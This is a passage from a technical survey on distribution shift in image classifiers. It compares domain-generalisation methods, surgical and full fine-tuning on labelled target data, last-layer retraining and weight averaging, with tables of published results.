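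Yu and colleagues recommend testing each network on several hidden environments, and starting from random weights or weights pre-trained without labels. When they re-evaluated ten methods this way, the ranking changed. DomainBed's ranking is therefore not final, but the change doesn't mean that specialised methods now beat plain training by a useful margin. Some leakage is also unavoidable, because researchers use the target environment as soon as they evaluate on it, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, and they evaluate on the same few benchmarks for years.

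Another reply is that stronger methods can build on the stronger baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept this possibility and say that their result does not refute earlier work. A recent example is RC-Align, by Yeom and colleagues, which combines practice on held-out source environments with a term that aligns images of the same class across environments. With settings chosen on source data, it averages 73.0% on the four datasets, compared with 68.9% for plain training and 72.0% for SWAD. On VLCS, adding only the alignment term to plain training raised the result from 77.5% to 79.6%, whereas adding only the practice, as in MLDG, gave 77.2%. This suggests that alignment across environments can help. But the baseline figures match DomainBed's published ones, so a new method is being compared with old runs, and RC-Align's lead over SWAD is only one point.

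Perhaps the best defence of generalisation methods is that their benefit depends on the kind of shift. In most of DomainBed's datasets, the right label for a given picture is the same in every environment, which leaves IRM little to add. The coloured digits are the exception, and there IRM and V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, reached about 67%, compared with 58% for plain training. Both methods can find the right solution, but they needed settings chosen on the hidden environment, because nobody could tell from source data alone how strongly to apply them.

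Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure for a team that cares about its worst camera. *Quantile risk minimisation* takes a chosen share of environments, say 90%, and minimises the loss that this share stays below. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this method tended to have lower losses than plain training in the worst environments of iWildCam and a molecular dataset. IRM and group DRO tended to have higher losses than plain training in these environments, although group DRO targets the worst source environment.

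*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) suggests looking at why a method fails as well as at its score. A network may fit its source data badly, for example because a penalty is too strong. Its features may mix up the target classes so thoroughly that no final layer could separate them. The target classes may be separable but lie in a different part of the feature space from the same classes in the source data. Or training may have missed a final layer that suits both source and target. In the last two cases, a few labelled target examples might be enough to correct the final layer. If the features mix up the classes, earlier layers have to change too.

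Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, observe that no algorithm has brought large improvements across all kinds of shift, and they doubt that one could. They think it more practical to find out where a given model works and where it fails. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise a similar doubt about their own datasets. They see no reason to assume that a network trained only on photographs can recognise cartoons, and say the easiest solution would be to collect and label a small set of cartoons.

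## How much does fine-tuning on labelled target data gain, and which layers should change?

If the camera-trap team labels a few hundred photographs from the river bank, it can fine-tune the whole network on them, or freeze most of it and change only one part. Either choice has raised accuracy by about 30 points on badly corrupted pictures. Most of that gain comes from having the labels, and a smaller, less reliable part comes from choosing the right layers.

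### The procedure and its settings

Target fine-tuning starts from the source-trained weights. A program passes small batches of labelled target photographs through the network and adjusts the weights after each batch. In its simplest form, the update for the weights θ_i of layer i is

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\hat L_{\text{target}}(\theta)\quad\text{for } i\in S$$

where L̂_target is the average loss on the batch, η is the *learning rate* and S is the set of layers allowed to change. All other layers keep their old weights. Full fine-tuning puts every layer in S, and linear probing puts only the last one there. The usual compromise, as *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (2026) describes it, is to freeze the first layers and tune the final ones. Lee and colleagues use the name *surgical fine-tuning* for tuning any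 small run of neighbouring layers, including the first.

The learning rate needs to be high enough to adapt the network to the target data but low enough to preserve what it learned from the source data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, Lee and colleagues tried rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and went up to 0.1 when they tuned only the last layer. They made 15 passes through the labelled pictures, checked accuracy on held-out target pictures during training and kept the version that scored highest. This *early stopping* matters because a large network can memorise a few hundred pictures if it trains for long enough.

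### Which layers worked best

Lee and colleagues divided each network into three or four blocks plus a last layer, tuned one part at a time and compared the results with full fine-tuning. The table shows results for six of their datasets. Living-17 and Entity-30 change the subtypes within each class, such as the kinds of vegetable. In CelebA, the classifier predicts whether a person is blond, and hair colour is spuriously correlated with gender.

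| Dataset | Labelled target pictures for tuning | No tuning | All layers | Best single part | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 1,000 per corruption | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| ImageNet-C | 5,000 per corruption | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First block |
| Living-17 | 850 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle block |
| Entity-30 | 1,500 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle block |
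| Waterbirds | 400 | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| CelebA | 400 | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

In every row, full fine-tuning gained at least 12 points over no tuning, and choosing the best part of the network to tune added another 0.4 to 4 points. Layer choice helped most on an artificial task that renumbers every CIFAR-10 class from y to 9 − y, a change that anyone who knew about it could reverse without training. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on this task from 0% to 85.9%, while tuning only the last layer instead raised it to 93.8%.

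Lee and colleagues describe these figures as average accuracies, but the untuned scores on Waterbirds and CelebA look like worst-group accuracies. The Waterbirds target set has equal numbers of each bird on each background, so a network that gets nearly every bird right on its usual background would average close to 50% even if it got all the others wrong.

The corruption results also come from specialised networks, each tuned on pictures with one corruption at the highest severity and tested on new pictures with the same corruption. Covering all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C this way takes 75,000 labelled pictures and 15 tuned networks.

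Some of the gain on ImageNet-C is available without target labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured a mean corruption error of 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and Lee and colleagues report 62.8% after full fine-tuning. Training partly on pictures repainted in other styles had already lowered the error to 69.3%, about half as much improvement as full fine-tuning. The comparison is rough, because Lee and colleagues tested at the highest severity and the other two figures average over all five, so the labels probably helped more than these figures suggest.

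### Camelyon17 and FMoW

For the hospital dataset, Camelyon17, and the satellite dataset, FMoW, Lee and colleagues used CLIP, a family of vision transformers pre-trained on web pictures with captions. They first trained it on the source data, then tuned it on 100 labelled pictures from the new hospital for Camelyon17 and on 62 labelled pictures from Africa, one per class, for FMoW. The embedding layer, the first in the model, turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers.

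They ran the experiments with two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. SGD applies one learning rate to every weight, and AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately. Standard deviations over three runs are in brackets.

| Dataset and optimiser | No tuning | All layers | Embedding layer | First three blocks | Last three blocks | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
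| Camelyon17, SGD | 86.2% | 92.3% (1.7) | 95.6% (0.4) | 92.5% (0.5) | 87.5% (4.1) | 90.1% (1.5) |
| Camelyon17, AdamW | 96.2% | 96.4% (0.4) | 96.9% (0.1) | 95.0% (0.2) | 96.6% (0.1) | 96.7% (0.1) |
| FMoW, SGD | 35.5% | 38.9% (0.5) | 36.0% (0.1) | 39.8% (1.0) | 44.9% (2.6) | 36.9% (5.5) |
| FMoW, AdamW | 41.7% | 29.2% (2.6) | 41.8% (0.1) | 26.7% (1.3) | 46.1% (2.3) | 42.6% (0.1) |
| FMoW, AdamW, larger network | 50.3% | 52.9% (1.2) | 50.1% (1.6) | 51.6% (0.9) | 52.4% (0.6) | 52.3% (0.3) |

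The SGD rows fit the pattern in the other experiments. Tuning the embedding layer gained 9.4 points on Camelyon17, which is close to an input-level shift. Tuning the last three blocks on only 62 images also gained 9.4 points on FMoW, which is closer to a feature-level shift.

The AdamW results considerably weaken the case for fine-tuning on labelled target data. On Camelyon17, training on the source data with AdamW and its own learning rate reached 96.2% with no labels from the new hospital, more than SGD reached with 100 labels and the best choice of layer. Fine-tuning the AdamW model on the labels then added at most 0.7 points. A team that had tried only SGD would have credited the labels with a gain that it could also have got from better source training.

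On FMoW with AdamW, full fine-tuning lowered the smaller network's accuracy by 12.5 points, while tuning only the last three blocks raised it by 4.4. With the larger network, full fine-tuning did best, but only by half a point. So layer choice mattered most where full fine-tuning was unstable. Its effect also depended on network design. On Living-17, Lee and colleagues' CLIP network reached 86.1% when they tuned only the third block and 77.3% when they tuned every layer, a much wider gap than with ResNet-50.

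### Why the right layer depends on the shift

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network:

$$f(x)=v^\top\phi(Bx)$$

The first layer B computes features, φ replaces negative values with zero, and the last layer v combines the results into a numerical prediction. Suppose the source-trained network is perfect on source data, and a corruption replaces each input x with Ax, where A is invertible. Changing the first layer to BA⁻¹ restores the original predictions, since BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing only the last layer may not help. If A negates every input and all the features were positive, φ now sets them all to zero, so the prediction is zero whatever v is.

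If the labels change instead, so that every correct answer is multiplied by t, multiplying v by t gives the right predictions. Changing only B can fail, because when t = −1 and all the entries of v are positive, no choice of B makes the output negative.

This explains why the wrong layer can be useless, but full fine-tuning can change the right layer as well. It does worse because it also changes layers that were already correct. Take a network without φ:

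$$f(x)=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_3x_3)$$

Let the right answer be x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and suppose that x₃ is always zero in the source data. Source training could end with v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0). The team then labels two target examples, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The right answer for both is 1.

If only the first layer can change, b₃ rises to 1 and nothing else changes, which makes the network correct on every input. If v can change too, training splits the correction between the layers. With very small steps, it ends at v ≈ 1.19, b₁ = b₃ ≈ 0.84 and b₂ = 1. The network is then correct on both labelled examples, but it outputs 1.19 instead of 1 for (0, 1, 0). It was correct on this input after training on the source data, but no labelled target example constrained that output during fine-tuning.

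A third labelled example, (0, 1, 0), would have prevented the error, which is why freezing helps less as labels accumulate. The general theorem has the same limit, because its proof that full fine-tuning fails requires the number of labelled examples, n, to be smaller than the number of source directions, so that some of them remain unprotected. First-layer tuning succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if n exceeds 10·d·ln(2/δ), where d is the number of new input directions. For one new direction and δ = 5%, 37 examples are enough. The theorem covers linear regression with noise-free labels and a single internal feature, a much simpler setting than a camera-trap classifier.

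Experiments on real networks gave similar results. On CIFAR-10-C, tuning the first block helped even with one labelled image per class, and its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as labels were added. Lee and colleagues also created artificial shifts by adding noise to the weights of one block. When the noise was in the first block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for full fine-tuning and 33.7% for tuning the last layer. When the noise was in a later block or the last layer, full fine-tuning came within one percentage point of the best result. Freezing the unaffected layers clearly helped only when the noise was in the first block.

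Freezing too many weights can remove all the benefit of pre-training. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies networks that approximate physical simulations, so it measures numerical error, not classification accuracy. Tuning only the normalisation layers and the output layer, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training a new network from random weights. With 1,000 target examples, full fine-tuning reached an error of 0.0387, against 0.0412 for a method that froze the pre-trained weights and added a small trainable module. These figures come from a single draw of the data.

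### Choosing the layers automatically

If the team at the river bank does not know what kind of shift it faces, it can tune each block in turn and compare the results on held-out target labels, as Lee and colleagues did for the best results above. This takes one training run per block, and the held-out labels cannot be used for training.

Their cheaper alternative, Auto-RGN, compares the gradient g of each group of weights with the weights θ themselves:

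$$\mathrm{RGN}=\frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2}$$

A large ratio suggests that the group needs to change a lot to fit the target data. On each pass through the data, the program rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each group's learning rate by its rescaled ratio. In a single run, this method beat full fine-tuning by 0.5 to 1.8 points on five of seven datasets and tied on the other two. Another criterion, which freezes layers whose gradients vary a lot between images, scored 17.3% on the renumbered classes, compared with 85.9% for full fine-tuning.

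*Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses changes in Fisher information during training to decide when to freeze each group of weights. Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the network's predictions.

*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) shows how easily a criterion for choosing layers can appear to work. Its diagnostic picked three of a network's seven layer groups, and correcting those three reduced the number of errors. But a test of all 35 possible choices of three groups ranked the diagnosed choice 11th, so a random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time. On ordinary test pictures, the results all lay within about 0.2 points of zero, so the choice of groups made little difference. The differences between layers are larger under a strong shift, but the same check applies.

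### How many labels does this take?

Lee and colleagues used 200 labelled pictures from the same hospital for that Camelyon17 result, 100 for training and 100 for choosing settings, with eight learning rates to compare. For FMoW they describe no separate selection set, although they state that they chose settings on held-out target data in every experiment.

A hundred labels are a blunt instrument for such choices. If a classifier's true accuracy is p, its score on n independent pictures has a standard error of

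$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 labelled pictures has a standard error of 4 points, so the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels.

| Independent test pictures | 95% margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 400 | ±3.9 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.0 points |
| 6,400 | ±1.0 point |

Testing two networks on the same pictures makes them easier to compare, because only the pictures that one gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between them. But if surgical tuning alone is right on nine pictures out of 100 and full fine-tuning alone is right on four, the five-point lead could still be due to chance. Two equally good networks would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

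Reporting the best score among several settings also overstates accuracy. If eight settings all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 86% on average on 100 pictures. In practice, the errors overlap, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem on Camelyon17 by reporting accuracy on the roughly 84,000 remaining pictures from the hospital. A team with 200 labels has no such reserve, so it needs a third set of labels, used for neither training nor selection, to know whether tuning worked.

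Camera traps widen the margin because they often take several pictures of one animal. If 100 labelled pictures come in bursts of ten, and the correlation between errors within a burst is 0.5, they carry as much information as about 18 independent pictures, and the margin grows from 8 to about 18 points. Labels from one foggy week are similarly limited if the classifier has to work all year. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) argues that, when only the normalisation layers change, success depends less on how far the target is from the source than on how well the labelled sample represents the whole target.

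Theoretical results differ on whether a small labelled target sample is enough. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a modest labelled target sample barely reduces the amount of source data needed to generalise. With noisy labels, this holds until the sample size reaches the order of 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated excess error. For an excess error of five percentage points, that is on the order of 400 examples, before allowing for the complexity of the classifier, and by then the target data are enough to learn from directly. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) gives a more favourable result because it assumes that the right classifier differs from a known starting model in only a few directions, so a few labels can guide the choice between candidates. Surgical fine-tuning makes a similar assumption, that only one block needs to change.

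Small labelled samples have often helped in practice. Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026), in *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, studied object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. They started with methods that adapt to unlabelled target pictures. Labelling 1% to 10% of those pictures and adding an ordinary supervised loss raised average precision by 1.7 to 18.3 points, with a predicted box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. Ten techniques that used the same labels in more elaborate ways added little, and their benefit depended on the adaptation method.

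### Domain-adjusted regression

Lee and colleagues write that fine-tuning on small labelled target sets substantially outperforms generalisation methods, citing two studies from 2022 that both retrain only the last layer. In one of them, *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) trained ResNet-50 on the source environments of PACS and similar datasets, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on labelled images from all the environments, including the held-out one. They call this "cheating" because the usual test forbids training on the held-out environment.

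Accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to that of a whole network trained on all the environments, although the gap was about five points in a few cases. Retraining the last layer of a network that had never trained on the source environments worked much less well. The network had evidently learned useful features from the source pictures, and the main problem was how its last layer combined them.

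Rosenfeld and colleagues used 80% of each environment for training, so on PACS the layer was retrained on about 2,000 labelled pictures from the hidden style on average, while the generalisation methods had none. This makes the comparison unequal. Because the target sample was not small, the claim that a small one would be enough is an extrapolation.

The study's own method, domain-adjusted regression (DARE), is a generalisation method that uses no target data. It rescales the frozen features separately for each source environment and trains one last layer β on the adjusted versions:

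$$\min_\beta\sum_e\mathbb E_e\Big[\ell\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf 1$$

Here x is the features of a picture, μ_e and Σ_e are their mean and covariance in environment e, and k is the number of classes. If haze at one camera halves every feature's response, dividing by that camera's spread restores the scale. CORAL, by contrast, retrains the features until their covariances match across environments. The constraint makes the classifier give every class equal probability for the average picture from each environment, so a camera's typical appearance cannot favour one species. At a new camera, DARE uses the average of the source adjustments, which works only if the new camera is not too different.

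DARE beat a plainly trained last layer on the same frozen features by about three points on OfficeHome, two on DomainNet (a larger collection in six styles) and one on PACS, but not on VLCS. These gains are much smaller than the gain from thousands of target labels. IRM and group DRO also did better on frozen features than in earlier tests that trained the whole network. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that when such methods help, they do so by improving the last layer.

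### Retraining the last layer against spurious correlations

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used standard training to fit a network to Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% when a grey background replaced the scenery. A second network, trained with no birds on unusual backgrounds, scored 38.4% and 94%. The networks could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave the background too much weight.

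Their fix, deep feature reweighting, discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. They repeat this on ten random balanced subsets, using a penalty that lets the layer drop unhelpful features, and average the weights.

The balanced set requires *group labels*, which record the background as well as the bird. The table compares worst-group accuracy for methods with different access to these labels. SSA uses the labelled validation set to infer the missing group labels in the training set. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither.

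| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | Training set, plus validation set for choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| SSA | Validation set, for training and settings | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for training and settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

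SSA is the fairest comparison for last-layer retraining because both methods had exactly the same information. Each does better on two datasets. Last-layer retraining is much simpler and needs much less compute, but these results do not support the idea that it substantially outperforms specialised training. They also do not test an unseen environment, since every group in the test also occurs in training. The gain from retraining also came with lower average accuracy on Waterbirds, which fell from 98.1% to 94.2% when Kirichenko and colleagues weighted the groups as in the training data, where the background is a reliable clue.

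A new last layer can only use features that the earlier layers provide. Kirichenko and colleagues joined complicated photographs to simple digits that predicted the class perfectly in training. The network learned too little about the photographs for retraining the last layer to recover that information fully. On ImageNet-C, retraining the last layer of ResNet-50 on ordinary and repainted pictures raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.7%, while training the whole network on both reached 45.7%. This fits the finding that corruptions call for changes to early layers. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

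### Giving both approaches the same labels

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, ran the comparison that the earlier studies lacked. They trained some networks plainly and others with methods designed to protect the worst group, then retrained the last layer of each on the same balanced, labelled set. On Waterbirds, the results were:

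| Training of the whole network | Worst-group accuracy before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

The specialised method led by almost 22 points before both networks received the labels and trailed by one point afterwards. Across six datasets of photographs, satellite images, X-rays and text, no specialised method kept a lead of more than one or two points, even though Izmailov and colleagues tuned group DRO, but not plain training, for worst-group performance. Specialised training had mostly improved the weighting of features in the last layer, which a small balanced set can do more directly.

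In their low-data-drift tests, Wiles and colleagues also gave every method the same few labelled examples of the rare conditions, but mixed them into the training data instead of saving them for a second stage. DANN made some of its clearest gains in these tests, but pre-training did better.

A fair test also has to let the specialised method make good use of its labels. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports that adaptation methods that align features with a discriminator, as DANN does, fail to benefit from extra target labels in their standard form. Its own version, VAADA, changes the training procedure to make use of them, for example by giving all layers the same high learning rate. Comparing fine-tuning with an unmodified method that is simply given labels could therefore make fine-tuning look better than it is. None of these studies takes a network trained with IRM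 or CORAL and fine-tunes it on a small labelled sample from a new hospital or camera, which is the comparison the river-bank team would most need.

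## When does fine-tuning make a classifier less robust?

Lee and colleagues tested each tuned network on more pictures of the kind they had tuned it on. A camera at the river bank is a harder case, because a network tuned on foggy photographs must still work when the fog lifts, and perhaps at another site next year. Fine-tuning can lower accuracy in those other settings, especially if the tuning pictures cover a narrow range of conditions and the original network worked well across a wider one.

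### Feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues explain one way this happens. Their simplified network computes features Bx from an input x and combines them with a last layer v, so its output is vᵀBx. The matrix B comes from pre-training. The task is new, so v starts at zero or at random. Linear probing trains only v. Full fine-tuning trains both, and the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

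$$\nabla_B\hat L=2\,v\,\big(XB^\top v-Y\big)^\top X$$

where the rows of X are the tuning inputs and Y holds the right answers. This gradient is built entirely from tuning inputs. Updates therefore change how B responds along the directions those inputs cover, and leave its response in every perpendicular direction as it was.

A small example shows the harm. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, and the network has one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which pre-training has set to the ideal values b₁ = b₂ = 1. The last layer v starts at 0. The tuning data has only one example, (1, 0), with the answer 1, so x₂ is always zero.

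Linear probing raises v to 1, and the network is then right on every input. Full fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together, while b₂ stays at 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops once v × b₁ = 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The network then gives the right answer for (1, 0) but outputs 0.79 instead of 1 for (0, 1). Stopping earlier would increase the error on (0, 1), because v rises towards 0.79 from below.

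How much fine-tuning harms the network depends on the starting value of v. If v starts at 2, fine-tuning lowers it to about 1.82, and the network's output for (0, 1) is far too high. If v starts at 1, the network already fits the tuning example, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

The general theorem gives a lower limit on the error under shifted conditions, at every moment of fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shifted}}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min\big(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert\big)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\varepsilon\right)$$

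Here k is the number of features, w⋆ is the correct overall rule, and φ measures how far the starting last layer is from the right one. The term cos θ is positive if every combination of features responds to some direction missing from the tuning data. The error in the pre-trained features is at most ε, and σ_min measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.

The proof has two cases. If the last layer stays far from the right one, the network is wrong in the missing directions, where the features have not changed. If the last layer gets close to the right one, the features must have changed a lot, because the last layer and the features change together. The network is then wrong on inputs like the tuning data. With perfect pre-trained features, linear probing has no error on shifted inputs.

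Kumar and colleagues also prove that, on new inputs like those in the training data, full fine-tuning does better than training only the last layer if the pre-trained features have some error, because no last layer can fully correct that error.

The remedy, which follows from the role of φ, is to train the last layer first with everything else frozen, then fine-tune the whole network. Kumar and colleagues prove that this avoids distortion when the pre-trained features are perfect, but in that case training the last layer alone would have been enough. They could not prove it for imperfect features.

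Target fine-tuning usually starts with a better last layer than this theory assumes. For example, a camera-trap network moved to a foggy site with the same species list already has a last layer trained for those species. Fine-tuning can still cause some distortion, as in the earlier example where the output for an input absent from the tuning data rose from 1 to 1.19.

### Scores for full fine-tuning and linear probing

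Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten shifts, using pre-trained networks with broad features. They tuned the networks on source data and used the shifted pictures only for evaluation. CIFAR-10.1 is a second test set for CIFAR-10, collected in nearly the same way as the first.

| Test pictures | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the tuning data (average of 6 datasets) | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
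| Shifted (average of 10 datasets) | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of each animal) | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which both closely copy the original test set, so full fine-tuning kept its advantage when the conditions barely changed. Linear probing's lead averaged seven points across all ten shifts, but nearly all of that came from DomainNet, ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because ordinary ImageNet networks misclassify them). On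 the other seven, the lead averaged about one point.

Probing before fine-tuning came within a point of the best score on every shift. It took about the same computing time as ordinary fine-tuning because the probing stage adds little.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether full fine-tuning had gone on too long. They chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted images themselves, which are normally reserved for testing. Full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing under the same rule.

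Direct measurements of the features support the theory less strongly. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar pictures by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted pictures by 0.0167. Familiar features moved farther, as the theory predicts, but shifted features moved almost as far, whereas in the linear theory features in the missing directions do not move at all. Probing first had a much clearer effect, cutting both distances to about 0.001.

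Probing does better than full fine-tuning on shifted pictures only when the pre-trained features are good. When Kumar and colleagues used an older pre-training method that gave weaker features, full fine-tuning could do better than probing on shifted pictures too.

### Effective robustness

A network that scores higher under shifted conditions may just be a better network everywhere. *Effective robustness* separates the two. Researchers take a large collection of ordinary networks and plot each one's accuracy on shifted pictures against its accuracy on standard ones. After a rescaling of both axes, the points lie close to a line on many datasets. If β(a) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with standard accuracy a, then the effective robustness of a network f is

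$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose networks with 80% standard accuracy typically score 70% on shifted images, and those with 60% typically score 48%. A network that scores 80% on standard images and 71% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of one point. A network that scores 60% and 55% has an effective robustness of seven points, although it makes more mistakes on both sets.

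In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the tuning data. They tuned networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and tested them on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet or CIFAR-10.1. In pre-trained networks, effective robustness rose until partway through tuning, then declined. By the end, none remained on ImageNet-V2, but some did on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

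The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pre-training datasets. Tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak than tuning on 5,000 random ones, but lower standard accuracy. Near the peak, the networks made unusual predictions and correctly classified about 10% of the images that every other network in the comparison got wrong.

Accuracy on the shifted pictures kept rising while effective robustness fell. It rose more slowly than the line predicts, so the network ended up as robust as any other network with its standard accuracy. Stopping fine-tuning when effective robustness peaked would therefore give a network with higher effective robustness but lower accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways of keeping high effective robustness at high accuracy, and none worked.

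They found the same pattern whether they tuned the whole network or only its last layer. Much of their evidence comes from CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the two mild shifts on which Kumar and colleagues also found linear probing worse than full fine-tuning. This may explain why their result seems to contradict the advantage of linear probing.

### A study of 31,000 fine-tuned networks

If fine-tuning for one set of conditions regularly reduced accuracy in others, networks that were more accurate in the first set would tend to be less accurate in the others. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs, all pre-trained on ImageNet, and tested each in environments other than the one they had tuned it on. Their 172 pairs of tuning and test datasets include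 camera-trap photos, hospital slides and drawings. They tuned some networks on all the available labelled examples and others on only 100 or 10 per class.

The pairs showed four patterns:

- Accuracy in the two environments rose together.
- Networks with nearly the same accuracy in the tuning environment differed widely in the other.
- Accuracy in the other environment was very low for every network.
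- The two accuracies had no clear relationship.

Wenzel and colleagues found no pair of datasets in which higher accuracy in the tuning environment tended to go with lower accuracy in the other. They conclude that raising accuracy in the tuning environment is still a good way to raise it elsewhere.

The larger study is compatible with the results on feature distortion. Kumar and colleagues compare two ways of tuning the same network, and variation among thousands of networks with different designs and settings can hide a difference between the two. They also mostly start from broader features than ImageNet pre-training provides, so tuning can do more damage. The larger study does rule out a general rule that a better fit to one environment means a worse fit to others.

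The second pattern matters most to a team choosing between tuned networks, because the team cannot tell from accuracy at the tuned site which network will work at the next one. Wenzel and colleagues found that the best predictor of a network's accuracy in a new environment was its accuracy in another environment it had not trained on. Accuracy on artificially corrupted pictures added little to the prediction. A few hundred labelled photographs from a third camera would therefore be a better test than photographs with synthetic fog.

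### Averaging the weights before and after tuning

Most remedies keep the tuned network close to the original one. The simplest comes from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). A *zero-shot* classifier needs no labelled examples of the task. CLIP, for instance, compares a picture with short descriptions such as "a photo of a zebra" and chooses the closest. The method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes such a network in the ordinary way and then averages each weight's values from before and after:

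$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.4 to 1.0 becomes 0.7. The result is a single network, so it runs as fast as before. Averaging works here because one network was fine-tuned from the other, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless classifier.

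*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) and *SAFT* (Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues, 2024) report results for the same size of CLIP network. Xiao's group fine-tuned it on all of ImageNet, and Nguyen's group used 16 pictures per class. Both groups had labels only for ordinary ImageNet pictures. In the table, "shifted" is the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings.

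| Method | All of ImageNet: standard | All of ImageNet: shifted | 16 per class: standard | 16 per class: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% | 66.7% | 57.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 80.7% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 56.2% |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 81.7% | 60.5% | 71.7% | 54.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 73.9% | 60.6% |
| Masked images | 82.4% | 64.6% | | |
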